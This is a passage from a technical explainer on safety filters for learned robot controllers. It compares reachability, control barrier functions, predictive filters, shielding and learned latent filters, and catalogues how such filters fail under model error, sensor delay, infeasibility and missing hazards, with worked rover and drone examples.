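The size of the certified set depends on the horizon N. The rover needs five steps to stop from full speed. With N = 6, the filter can let it hold full speed for one step and still plan a stop. With N = 5, a rover at full speed would have to brake at once, even if the nearest obstacle were a kilometre away. With N = 3, the filter can't certify any speed above 0.48 m/s. He and colleagues' recursion would produce the same sets after six, five and three rounds. The predictive filter checks whether a single state is in the set each time, instead of computing the whole set.

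A predictive filter with a well-chosen horizon is less intrusive than a barrier function. At full speed and a gap of 0.5 m, the predictive filter with N = 6 does not intervene. At 0.45 m, it brakes the rover at about 0.6 m/s², while the barrier filter with γ = 2 requires 1.4 m/s².

The terminal set S_f can include states in which the system is still moving. For an aeroplane, which cannot stop in mid-air, these could be states along a circling path. Wabersich and colleagues mention safe repeating orbits as one way to build the set. For a balancing machine, a common choice is a small region around the balanced position where a simple linear controller is known to work.

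The induction assumes that the system arrives at x_1. If a disturbance pushes it elsewhere, the leftover plan may no longer work. Robust versions therefore plan a path for the undisturbed system and surround it with a "tube" that contains every possible deviation. If a tracking controller can keep the rover within 2 cm of its planned path, for example, the plan must stay 0.22 m from the obstacle instead of 0.2 m and leave some braking power unused for corrections. Designing such tubes is complicated, and Wabersich and colleagues count this among the method's main drawbacks.

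The other drawback is the amount of computation needed during operation. Schoellig and colleagues note that with linear equations of motion and flat-sided constraint sets, the problem is still a quadratic program. With nonlinear equations, it becomes a nonconvex problem over the whole horizon, which has to be solved within one control period. Designers can soften the constraints so that the solver always gives an answer, but then the system may break a constraint and may not return to the safe set.

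### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding avoids most of this effort by simulating a fixed fallback controller instead of searching for a plan. The monitor simulates one step of the proposed action u_L followed by the fallback, and checks whether the system reaches S_f within H steps without entering the failure set. If it does, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, and the check at the previous step has already shown that it can bring the system to S_f. For the rover, the fallback is full braking, and the takeover rule in the previous section gives the same result without a simulation because the braking distance has a formula.

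With bounded disturbances, the monitor simulates sets of states. If X_1 contains every state that could follow the proposed action, the later sets are

X_{i+1} = { f(x, π_b(x), d) : x in X_i, d in D },

where π_b is the fallback controller. The action passes if none of these sets touches F and the last one lies entirely inside S_f. In practice a computer often has to replace the exact sets with slightly larger ones that are easier to calculate, which makes the filter more cautious.

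The fallback limits which states can be certified, whereas a predictive filter can search for other manoeuvres. However, simulation is much easier to run on time than optimisation, and it works with any fallback, including one with no convenient formula.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot remains safe in an unmapped, stationary environment if it treats any space as a possible obstacle until its sensors confirm the space is free. A monitor allows an action only if the robot could still brake to a stop inside the known free space. As the robot sees more, this space can only grow, so a stop that was safe at one step is still safe at the next. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position and that its sensors never report an occupied place as free.

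Backup barrier functions also simulate where a fixed backup controller would take the machine, but they intervene more smoothly, by imposing a barrier condition along the predicted path. Wabersich and colleagues describe a racing drone flown by a human pilot, where such a filter kept the drone inside a permitted area at about 100 km/h using only its onboard sensors and computer.

### Shields from temporal-logic rules

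Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events. Temporal logic expresses them by adding operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. Consider a robot in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with a dock in cell 0. It can move one cell per step, and an alarm may sound at any time. After an alarm, the robot must reach the dock within three moves:

G(alarm → F≤3 dock).

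A program first translates the rule into a finite automaton, which records the part of the past that the rule depends on. Here the automaton is a countdown with five values: no alarm, or three, two, one or zero moves left. Combining it with the six cells gives 30 states. The failure set contains the five states in which no moves are left and the robot is not at the dock.

The program then works backwards, much as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that each state is simply safe or unsafe. It starts with the set W_0 of all states that are not failures and repeatedly computes

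W_{i+1} = { q in W_i : some action leads from q into W_i, whatever the environment does }.

With one move left, the robot must be in cell 0 or 1. With two moves left it must be no further than cell 2, and with three no further than cell 3. The alarm could sound just as the robot enters a cell, so moving from cell 3 to cell 4 is unsafe even when the alarm is silent. Every round removes at least one state or ends the calculation, so the program always finishes.

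The finished shield is a table of safe actions for each state. During operation, it looks up each action the learned controller proposes and replaces any that is not in the table. According to Schoellig and colleagues, researchers originally proposed shielding for reinforcement learning, where the table can restrict which actions the learner tries while exploring.

A rule without a deadline needs different treatment because there is no failure set to avoid. If the robot only has to return to the dock "eventually", it has not broken the rule at any particular moment, however long it stays away. Adding a deadline changes the rule into one that a shield can enforce step by step.

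To apply the method to a continuous machine, engineers divide its state space into cells and, for each cell, list every cell the machine could move to from any point inside it. If the list omits a possible transition, the proof no longer covers the real machine. Large cells also make the shield more restrictive. With cells 0.1 m long, the shield must treat the rover as if it were at the end of its cell nearer the obstacle, which can reduce the usable space by 0.1 m. Smaller cells reduce this loss, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in the reachability grid.

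### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost before use | Cost at each step | Certified set | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Exponential in the number of state variables | Very low: look up V | Maximal, apart from grid error | Model and disturbance bounds |
| Control barrier function | Varies: finding and proving h can be hard | Low: usually a small quadratic program | Often smaller than maximal | Model, actuator limits and a valid h |
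| Predictive safety filter | Low to moderate: a small terminal set, and tubes if robust | High: plan over N steps | Grows with the horizon, towards the maximal set | Model, disturbance bounds if robust, and a terminal set |
| Model predictive shielding | Low, if a good fallback exists | Moderate: one simulation, or a set calculation if robust | States from which the fallback can reach S_f in time | Model, disturbance bounds if robust, a fallback and a terminal set |
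| Temporal-logic shield | Grows with the number of states in the model and the automaton | Very low: look up a table | Maximal for the finite model | Every possible transition, and rules in formal notation |

Wabersich and colleagues compared the three main methods for continuous systems on a simulated inverted pendulum. The pendulum had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright and below 0.6 radians per second, with a motor limited to 3 newton-metres. For six seconds the controller applied full torque, reversing direction every two seconds. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians from upright, so there are many states inside the limits from which it cannot keep the pendulum within them.

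The reachability calculation used a grid of 101 by 201 points and took about a minute on a laptop. It certified a much larger set than the barrier function, whose ellipse covers only about a fifth of the permitted combinations of angle and speed. The barrier filter's output was smooth, while the reachability filter still chattered somewhat because it switched between two controllers. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead was both smooth and permissive, and it changed the controller's actions least, but it needed several orders of magnitude more online computation. With a horizon of two steps, it changed the actions more than any other filter in the test.

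Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter would do if it were given all the controller's future proposals in advance. It overrode the controller for roughly the first two seconds and let every later action through. The practical filters interfered much more in total, even though two of them made the smallest change they could at each step. This suggests that a learned controller that can output its next few actions in advance would give a predictive filter useful information.

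A pendulum with two state variables is the easiest case for reachability, and the result would be very different for a walking robot. For a small system with a reliable model, reachability is usually the best choice because it gives the largest safe set and leaves little to compute during operation. When there are too many variables for a grid, a predictive filter or a simulated fallback is usually more practical, provided the onboard computer is fast enough. A barrier function is a good option when someone has already found a good h or when the controller has to react very quickly.

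Engineers can also combine the methods. Wabersich and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that keeps its feet on safe footholds by applying barrier constraints in two layers, a predictive controller that plans ahead and a faster filter that corrects the motor commands. Other designs use the value function from a reachability calculation as the barrier function, which keeps the large safe set and removes the abrupt switching. For systems too large to compute on a grid, researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function or the barrier function.

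## Can the filter itself be learned from data?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is practical only up to about six state variables. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 36: 12 joint angles, 12 joint speeds and 12 variables for the position, orientation and motion of its body. At 100 grid points per variable, the grid would have 10⁷² points.

Cloth and liquids are harder still, because nobody can write down their state as a short list of numbers. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a robot arm that must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. An exact method would need the position of every Skittle, the shape of the soft bag, and equations for how the gripper, bag, Skittles and table push on one another. The robot has only two cameras, which cannot see inside the bag, and each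 image consists of nearly 200,000 numbers.

A neural network can approximate the value function or a barrier function without a grid, because it computes a value for any state from its weights. But it may be wrong about states that its training data covered poorly.

### Training a safety value

The training is based on a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Without disturbances, the safety version is

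V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) },

where g is the present safety margin. This equation has false solutions. If g never falls below −1, for example, then V = −1 everywhere satisfies it, although this would make every state unsafe. The exact calculation avoids the problem by starting from V = g, but a neural network starts from random weights. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ slightly below 1 (unrelated to the barrier constant γ in the previous section):

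V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

This equation has only one solution, and exact repeated updates approach it from any starting point.

Discounting makes the value somewhat too optimistic because later failures count for less. At full speed and a gap of 0.38 m, the rover can no longer stop 0.2 m short of the obstacle, and the true value is −0.02 m. With γ = 0.9 the discounted value is +0.02 m, so a filter would treat the state as safe. With γ = 0.99 it is −0.016 m, which is correctly negative. Designers therefore keep γ close to 1 and require a small positive margin ε.

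A common training method uses two networks. The critic, Q(x, u), estimates the safety value if the machine takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The actor, π(x), proposes the safest action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The machine or a simulator takes an action u in state x. The program stores x, u, the margin g(x) and the next state x′.
2. The program draws a batch of stored steps and computes a target for each: y = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), Q(x′, π(x′)) }.
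3. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (Q(x, u) − y)².
4. It adjusts the actor to increase Q(x, π(x)).

Suppose the rover holds full speed for one step at a gap of 0.5 m, where g = 0.3 m, and the critic assigns the best action in the next state a value of 0.05 m. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.003 + 0.0495 = 0.0525 m. If the critic's previous estimate for holding speed was 0.2 m, the update lowers it. The target is still above the true value of 0.02 m, but it should improve as the critic's estimate for the next state improves. Errors can spread in the same way, because each target depends on the critic's estimates.

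After training, the critic serves as the monitor and the actor as the fallback:

u = u_L if Q(x, u_L) ≥ ε, and u = π(x) otherwise.

### Latent safety filters

To train a filter on camera images, researchers need a substitute for the equations of motion. They use a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of actions. Its encoder compresses the images into a shorter list of numbers z, the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. A latent safety filter uses z as the state and the transition model in place of f.

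The margin g is learned from recorded images that people label as safe or failed. A classifier learns to give positive values to the safe images and negative values to the failed ones. Labelling is easy because a spill is visible once it has happened. The value function then has to learn how early the spill became unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy illustrate the difference between the classifier and the value function with a simulated arm that lifts a block from between two others without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the learned value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

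The critic and actor train on sequences that the world model predicts, so this stage causes no real spills. However, the world model cannot predict failures unless it has trained on recordings of them. For the Skittles task, the researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random actions, 150 successful lifts, and 150 spills.

They also tested the method on a simulated car with only three state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. They then tried the filter's fallback from 250 states in which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle, and it succeeded from 240. A network that received the true state instead of images succeeded from 246.

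On the real arm, the filter supervised a deliberately flawed controller, trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag. Spills fell from 11 in 15 attempts to 4 in 15, and three of those four involved a single sweet. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar while the transition model had not learned how they move.

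A latent state can also lack information needed to judge safety. An opaque cup may look the same whether it is full or empty. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two problems found in hardware experiments. Some latent states don't show whether the system is safe now, and others show a failure only once it has happened. Training with additional kinds of sensor data helps with the first problem, and calibrating the filter against its observed errors helps with the second.

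A new safety rule normally requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids retraining by defining failure as similarity, in the latent space, to an example that users can change during operation. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained one filter to follow written rules such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task with camera input, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. They took the failure labels from the simulator because vision-language models were not reliable enough. The most accurate of the eleven they tested detected only 56.4% of failures.

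### Preventing spills without stopping the task

The safest thing to do with an open bag is often to leave it on the table. A filter that switches to the safest action can therefore prevent the spill and the task along with it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, measured this on the Skittles task with a controller that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They made 60 attempts with each filter, 20 from each of three starting positions:

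| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition with an ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier condition with a smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Overall, the switching filter replaced spills with stalls and did not increase the number of successful lifts. The smoother filter instead samples thousands of possible actions and picks the one closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies

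Q(z, u) − ε ≥ c (Q(z, π(z)) − ε),

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.85, for example, an action must preserve at least 85% of the margin that the safest action would leave. This lets the filter remove only the dangerous part of a movement. When the researchers commanded a fixed, unsafe diagonal lift, it slid the bag along the table. Checking 7,600 actions took about 10 milliseconds.

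The third row of the table shows that the barrier condition alone was not enough. An ordinary classifier gives nearly the same high score to all safe states and a very low one to failures, so the value function derived from it also drops suddenly. Until the robot is close to that drop, the critic gives risky and safe actions nearly the same value. The researchers therefore penalised steep changes in the classifier's output between safe and failed examples, which produced a gradual slope from the same yes-or-no labels.

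They also took half of the critic's training sequences from a task controller, because the actor's cautious behaviour includes few of the lifting actions that the critic later has to evaluate. Without this change, the filter allowed spills in 20% of trials with the fixed lift.

The remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where the filter sometimes pushed the robot into situations that its controller had not trained on. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by only slowing or stopping the robot along its planned path. In three simulated tasks near a moving object, the robot succeeded in 69% of runs with this filter, 91% without a filter, and 4% with a barrier filter that could push it off its path. Their filter calculates everywhere the robot and the object could be, and is not learned. Its formal guarantee depends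 on known limits on measurement errors and the object's motion.

### Moving the threshold after errors

A fixed threshold ε is a guess about how wrong the critic might be. Engineers can instead use conformal inference to set the threshold from measured errors. In the basic method, they collect past prediction errors, sort them and choose a bound that covers the desired share. With 99 past errors and a target of covering 90% of cases, the bound is the 90th smallest error. The next error has at least a 90% chance of staying within it, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint distribution. A moving robot violates this condition because each state depends on the one before, and the filter's decisions influence which states come next.

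Adaptive conformal inference drops this condition and keeps correcting the bound during operation. Let r be the target error rate and r_t the rate currently used to choose the bound. After each step,

r_{t+1} = r_t + η(r − err_t),

where η sets the speed of adjustment and err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With r = 0.2 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers r_t by 0.04, which makes the bound more cautious, and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one prediction in five misses. If r_t starts at 0.2, the theorem guarantees that the actual share of misses is within 1.7 percentage points of 20% after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, it guarantees only 17 points.

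Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, built this rule into a filter they call Adaptive Conformal Filtering. After every step, the filter uses the new observation to recompute the critic's target and records how far the critic had overestimated it. If q is the current bound on these overestimates, the filter allows an action when

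Q(z, u_L) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) g(z).

When the critic's predictions have been too optimistic, q grows and the fallback takes over earlier. After too many misses, q becomes infinite and the fallback takes over regardless of what the controller proposes. If the predictions are accurate for long enough, q can return to zero.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that had trained at constant speed. When they randomly disturbed its speed and steering, the number of unsafe steps in a run of about 600 fell from 3.4 with a fixed threshold to 2.4. The difference was much larger in CarGoal, a harder simulation with fixed and movable obstacles. These are averages for runs of 1,000 steps:

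| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, r = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter with r = 0.1 cut unsafe steps by a factor of seven and used the fallback only slightly more. Most of the loss in task performance came from using any filter. However, the table counts a step as "unsafe" when the learned value was too low, so it does not measure collisions.

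The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, has the same limitation. In the long run, at most a share r of the controller's actions lead to a learned value below ε, but those actions could all occur just before a collision. If the latent state lacks the relevant information, the learned value can stay high while the real danger grows, and the filter will record no error. The method also doesn't prove that the fallback is safe.

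*When World Models Lie* (2026) instead applies adaptive conformal inference to the world model's predictions. It compares predicted latent states with those inferred from new observations, uses the errors to build a set of plausible states, and takes the lowest safety value in that set. This addresses cases where the world model predicts harmless results for dangerous actions, though the safety value is still learned.

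### Certificates and bounds

For linear systems, a filter can be learned and then checked. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the predictive safety filter, which is a quadratic program when the equations of motion are linear. Engineers normally calculate the program's constraints from those equations. Yin and colleagues instead learn the constraints by reinforcement learning, penalizing violations of safety limits and changes to the controller's action.

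Their certificate is based on a search for a counterexample, which is a state in the proposed safe set and a controller action for which the filter's output would take the system out of the set. The optimality conditions of the quadratic program allow this search to be written as a single optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is hard, but a computer can calculate an upper limit on the worst violation. If that limit is zero or less, no counterexample exists and the filter keeps the system in the set, but a positive limit is inconclusive.

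Training the filter needs no model, but certifying it requires the linear equations of motion. The certificate also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, while the trained filter usually stops after a few iterations, such as ten. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole under heavy noise, the unfiltered controller broke the limits in 85% of steps and an ordinary neural-network filter did so in 9.6%. The learned quadratic program had no violations and needed about 60,000 operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional predictive filter. These simulations do not certify safety, and a certificate for linear systems would not cover the simulated cart, which is nonlinear.

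Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, put a bound on needless interventions. Their filter predicts the state after the proposed action and samples N possible continuations that end in a known safe set, such as a complete stop. If none is safe, the filter rejects the action and follows the last safe continuation it found. With a correct model, this keeps the system safe however few continuations the filter samples, but too few will cause unnecessary interventions. They prove that if

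N ≥ (2/p)(ln(1/β) + 1)

and the filter intervenes, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of drawing a safe continuation was at most p. For p = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 samples.

The bound depends on how the filter draws its samples. If it samples mainly to the left of an obstacle, it can meet the bound and still miss a safe route on the right. Park and colleagues tested the filter on a learned controller that steered five vehicles through a junction. Without the filter, 15 of the 100 test cases would have ended in a collision. The filter prevented all 15, but it intervened in 38 cases, at least 23 of which would have ended without a collision anyway.

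### Language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies learned safety values to language models that take actions. The state is an encoding of the agent's history of text observations and actions. The failure set contains real outcomes, such as a collision or a shopping basket over budget, and the fallback is a small language model trained to recover from danger. In a simulated driving task, this filter gave all three agents a higher success rate than a guardrail that could only refuse. The guardrail had fewer recorded failures, but only because the simulation stopped when it refused, whereas a moving car cannot stop instantly. In the shopping task, the recovery model kept seven of eight baskets within a $50 budget, as many as the much larger GPT-4o did. In the driving task, however, the filter's monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which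 the fallback would fail to recover. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of actions, which many tasks for language-model agents lack.

### Which guarantees survive?

Learning the value function removes the basis for the robust guarantee, because the exact calculation covers every state and disturbance, while training only reduces the average error on sampled states. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy note that even a perfect solution of the latent Bellman equation would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier.

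With a reliable model, engineers can restore the guarantee by checking the learned parts during operation. Model predictive shielding, for example, can use a learned actor as its fallback. A poor actor causes extra interventions, but it can't make the filter accept an unsafe action. The proof still depends on the model and the disturbance bounds.

There is no such model for a bag of sweets, so the evidence has to come from trials. No spills in 60 attempts is a good result, but even if the attempts were independent and typical of later use, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand, at the same confidence, would take about 3,000 attempts without a spill.

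## What can make a safety filter fail?

A safety filter with a correct proof can still let a machine crash if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Engineers usually respond by adding a safety margin, such as by making a rover brake earlier. The extra margin helps with some false assumptions but not others, and it sometimes makes an accident more likely.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Does more margin help? |
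|---|---|---|
| The model matches the machine and its surroundings | The floor is icy, or another car swerves | Yes, up to the error it allows for |
| The monitor knows the present state | A sensor overestimates the distance to an obstacle | Yes, if the error has a known limit |
| The filter acts in time | Measurements arrive late, or a calculation overruns | Only where there is room for it |
| A permitted action always exists | The brakes are too weak, or constraints conflict | Only if the filter also acts earlier |
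| The failure set contains every hazard | The filter checks for obstacles but not for stairs | No |
| The fallback is safe where the machine uses it | A car stops in fast traffic | No |
| Nobody falsifies the measurements | An attacker changes the position signal | Rarely |
| The filter and the learned controller fail separately | Both rely on the same faulty camera | No |

### When the model is wrong

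At its full speed of 0.8 m/s, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to its fallback no later than 0.41 m from the obstacle. If it switches there and brakes at 1.6 m/s², as the model assumes, it stops 0.21 m from the obstacle. If ice halves the braking to 0.8 m/s², the rover needs 0.4 m and stops 1 cm away. At 0.7 m/s² it needs 0.46 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.26 m/s. Full braking is still the fallback's best option, but it starts too late.

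Cars have the same problem. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) describes simulations of automatic emergency braking in 925 real crash situations. A system that had no information about the road's friction avoided 36.4% of the crashes. When the researchers gave it the correct friction and also removed one of its conditions for braking, it avoided 62.3%.

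The standard defence is to set a limit on how far reality may differ from the model and design for the worst case within it. In a barrier filter, this means tightening the constraint. Beger, Chen and Hirche (2026), in *Where to Put Safety?*, give the discrete-time form

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) + L w,

where w is the largest disturbance in one step and L is the most that h can change per unit of disturbance. The extra term L w means that the ordinary condition still holds after the worst disturbance. A switching filter can include a similar allowance. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, estimate the barrier value one step ahead and subtract the largest possible error of that estimate. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over.

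A tighter filter makes the rover keep farther from obstacles or drive more slowly. If unmodelled pushes can move the rover by up to 1 cm per step and γ is 0.2, the rover may stand still only where h is at least 5 cm, and it must back away where h is smaller. To allow for braking of only 0.7 m/s², the fallback must take over at 0.67 m instead of 0.41 m, on dry floors as well as icy ones. The learned controller would regain control at 1.07 m from the nearest obstacle instead of 0.81 m, so it could not regain control in a corridor less than about 2.1 m wide. Alternatively, the rover could keep the old takeover distance and drive no faster than 0.53 m/s. Even with the longer distance, it would crash if braking fell below 0.48 m/s².

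It is also hard to know how large a disturbance a filter should allow for. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) describes tests on a real robot arm that had to stay on one side of a boundary. The model error was far larger on the hardware than in simulation, and an ordinary barrier filter let the arm cross the boundary. A disturbance bound calculated from earlier data did not adapt when the disturbance changed. Conformal inference adjusted the bound during operation to follow these changes, but at a 90% confidence level, so about one error in ten could still exceed it.

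Limiting the disturbance at every instant makes a filter very cautious in wind, because it must be safe even if the strongest gust never stops. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) instead limits the total disturbance over time, which allows for strong but brief gusts. This would suit wind better than ice, because ice causes a persistent error that eventually exceeds any limit on the total.

The model also has to cover people and other vehicles. Musau and colleagues' filter for a small racing car predicts an opponent's path by assuming that it will briefly hold its speed and direction, so the prediction is wrong if the opponent swerves. Kim (2026) points out in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that a moving obstacle can reduce the safety margin whatever the robot does, so a guarantee needs a limit on the obstacle's speed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in the half second that the rover needs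 to stop. A larger margin gives the rover more time, but the rover cannot outrun someone who keeps walking towards it.

### When measurements are wrong or late

Many proofs assume that the filter receives the exact state. Wabersich and colleagues, for example, assume continuous, direct measurements throughout their tutorial. If the rover overestimates a gap by 5 cm, it stops 5 cm closer to the obstacle. If it is moving at 0.8 m/s but measures 0.7 m/s, it calculates a stopping distance of 0.15 m instead of 0.2 m and again stops about 5 cm closer. An extra 10 cm of margin would cover both errors.

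Delay reduces the safety margin in proportion to speed. If the rover's measurements are a quarter of a second old, the rover has travelled 0.2 m since the sensor took them, which is almost its entire clearance. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, studied delay in simulated drones that had to pass through a gate 2.31 m wide. The drones share a radio channel and take turns to transmit, so their information about one another gets older as the swarm grows. With turns of 5 milliseconds, that information can be half a second old in a swarm of 100.

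Each drone's barrier filter is designed to keep its centre at least 0.7 m from its neighbours' centres, and a collision occurs at 0.3 m. Drones approaching each other at 4.0 to 5.1 m/s cover the 0.4 m between those distances in 78 to 100 milliseconds. When a full round of transmissions took 250 milliseconds, 7% of the drones collided in a swarm of 25, 48% in a swarm of 50, and 95% in a swarm of 100. No drones collided when the measurements were equally noisy but current. The simulated drones fly on after a collision and can collide again, so these figures probably overstate the losses in a real swarm.

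A larger safety margin made the swarm less safe. Raising the required distance between drones from 0.7 m to 0.9 m increased the share that collided in the swarm of 50 from 48% to 72%. At 1.3 m, the share was still 63%. The drones crowded in front of the gate had no room for the wider spacing, so the filters had to relax their constraints, mostly where the drones were closest together.

Predicting where the neighbours are now worked much better. Fitting a straight line to each neighbour's last four reported positions reduced collisions from 48% to 3%, and a small neural network prevented them all. But at a shorter delay that had caused no collisions without prediction, the network's errors made 0.4% of the drones collide. A predictor that assumed every neighbour was following its planned route increased collisions to 92%, because it did not account for the crowd slowing them down.

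The duration of an error matters as well as its size. With a round of 125 milliseconds, no drone in the swarm of 100 collided when the simulated measurement error changed every 10 milliseconds. When each error lasted until the next transmission, as it would on a real receiver, 48% of the drones collided. A filter can average out brief errors, but a lasting one keeps pushing the drone in the wrong direction.

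A safety filter can also fail when commands take effect late. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) explains why a filter should check a delayed command against the predicted state in which it will take effect, rather than the present state. The prediction has to include the effects of commands already on their way. For shields, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to build the worst-case delay into the calculation of safe actions, and reports a test on simulated cars at junctions with pedestrians.

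Where the filter runs also affects the delay. A remote computer can plan further ahead, but it receives older measurements. In Beger and colleagues' formula, with γ = 0.2 and a disturbance that neither grows nor fades, a known two-step delay reduces the disturbance a filter can tolerate to about 22% of its value without the delay. A filter on the machine has newer measurements but may react late or get stuck. Beger and colleagues therefore propose using both, with the remote controller reserving some actuator power for the local filter.

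Late data can be hard to detect because a new estimate may come from an old measurement. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends judging freshness by when the sensor took the measurement, using a clock that all components share. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) adds that proposed actions should have an expiry time. If the learned controller misses its deadline, the filter can then discard the old plan and switch to the fallback.

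### When no permitted action is left

A barrier filter guarantees safety only if its optimisation problem has a solution at every step. Kim finds that researchers often don't check this, and that the omission goes unnoticed when the test robot can stop at once. Many robot arms, for example, accept speed commands, and their models treat a command of zero as an immediate stop. Success on such a model is weak evidence that the filter will work on a machine with inertia.

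*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) shows how sharply a filter's performance can change with the acceleration limit. At a limit of 0.5 m/s², the filter's problem had no solution at 352 time steps, and the drone ended up 1.4 m inside an obstacle. At 0.75 m/s², the problem always had a solution and the drone avoided the obstacles. The run that crashed also followed the desired path most closely, so a test that measured only tracking accuracy would have ranked it first.

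Crowding can cause the same problem, because every obstacle adds a constraint. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested several filters on a simulated humanoid robot. With a barrier filter, the robot spent 0 time steps in collision among 5 obstacles, 35 among 15 obstacles, and 106 among 30 obstacles. A filter that pushes the robot away from nearby obstacles did worse, with 0, 258 and 646 time steps in collision. Some runs repeatedly returned "No Solution", but the researchers did not count how often, so it is unclear how many collisions these failures explain.

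It is usually too late to adjust the filter once it has run out of solutions. In an example in *On the Degree of Safety* (2026), doubling a barrier parameter at that moment restored a solution only temporarily. By then, even maximum braking could not keep the system safe, though earlier action could have.

Tightening the constraints to account for disturbances can also leave the filter with no permitted action. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) works out when the tightened constraints are compatible with the actuator limits, and its guarantee holds only while they are. Some filters are designed so that a solution always exists. The one in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) found a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test and always respected the actuator limits. However, its barrier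 function is learned, so its protection against collisions is only approximate.

### Missing hazards and harmful fallbacks

A filter prevents only the failures its designers specified. If the rover approaches a staircase leading down, its distance sensors may detect no obstacle, and the filter will then let it drive on. Making the rover brake earlier for obstacles would not prevent the fall.

Gao and colleagues describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding such gaps. Engineers go through the commands a controller can give and ask what happens if it omits one, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for too long. This finds many hazards but is not guaranteed to find them all.

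General rules don't fully solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues also describe RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots controlled by language models. It turns a rule such as "do not harm anyone" into specific restrictions, for example that the robot must not enter an area where a person is standing. In tests, RoboGuard reduced the success rate of malicious instructions from 92.3% to 2.3%. But if the description of the scene leaves out the person, RoboGuard has no basis for forbidding the area.

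The fallback can also be the wrong response. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over, and cutting the power to a robot arm may make it drop what it is holding. The international standard for machine stops therefore distinguishes between cutting power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping with the power left on. Gao and colleagues recommend an ordered list of fallbacks, from which the machine picks one that does not depend on the failed part.

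Braking to avoid a hazard ahead may put a car in danger from the traffic behind. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² from 30 m/s (108 km/h) stops in 50 m. A lorry following at the same speed that brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of one second needs 105 m, so it will hit the car unless it was at least 55 m behind. A larger margin in front would make the car brake more often and so expose it to this danger more often.

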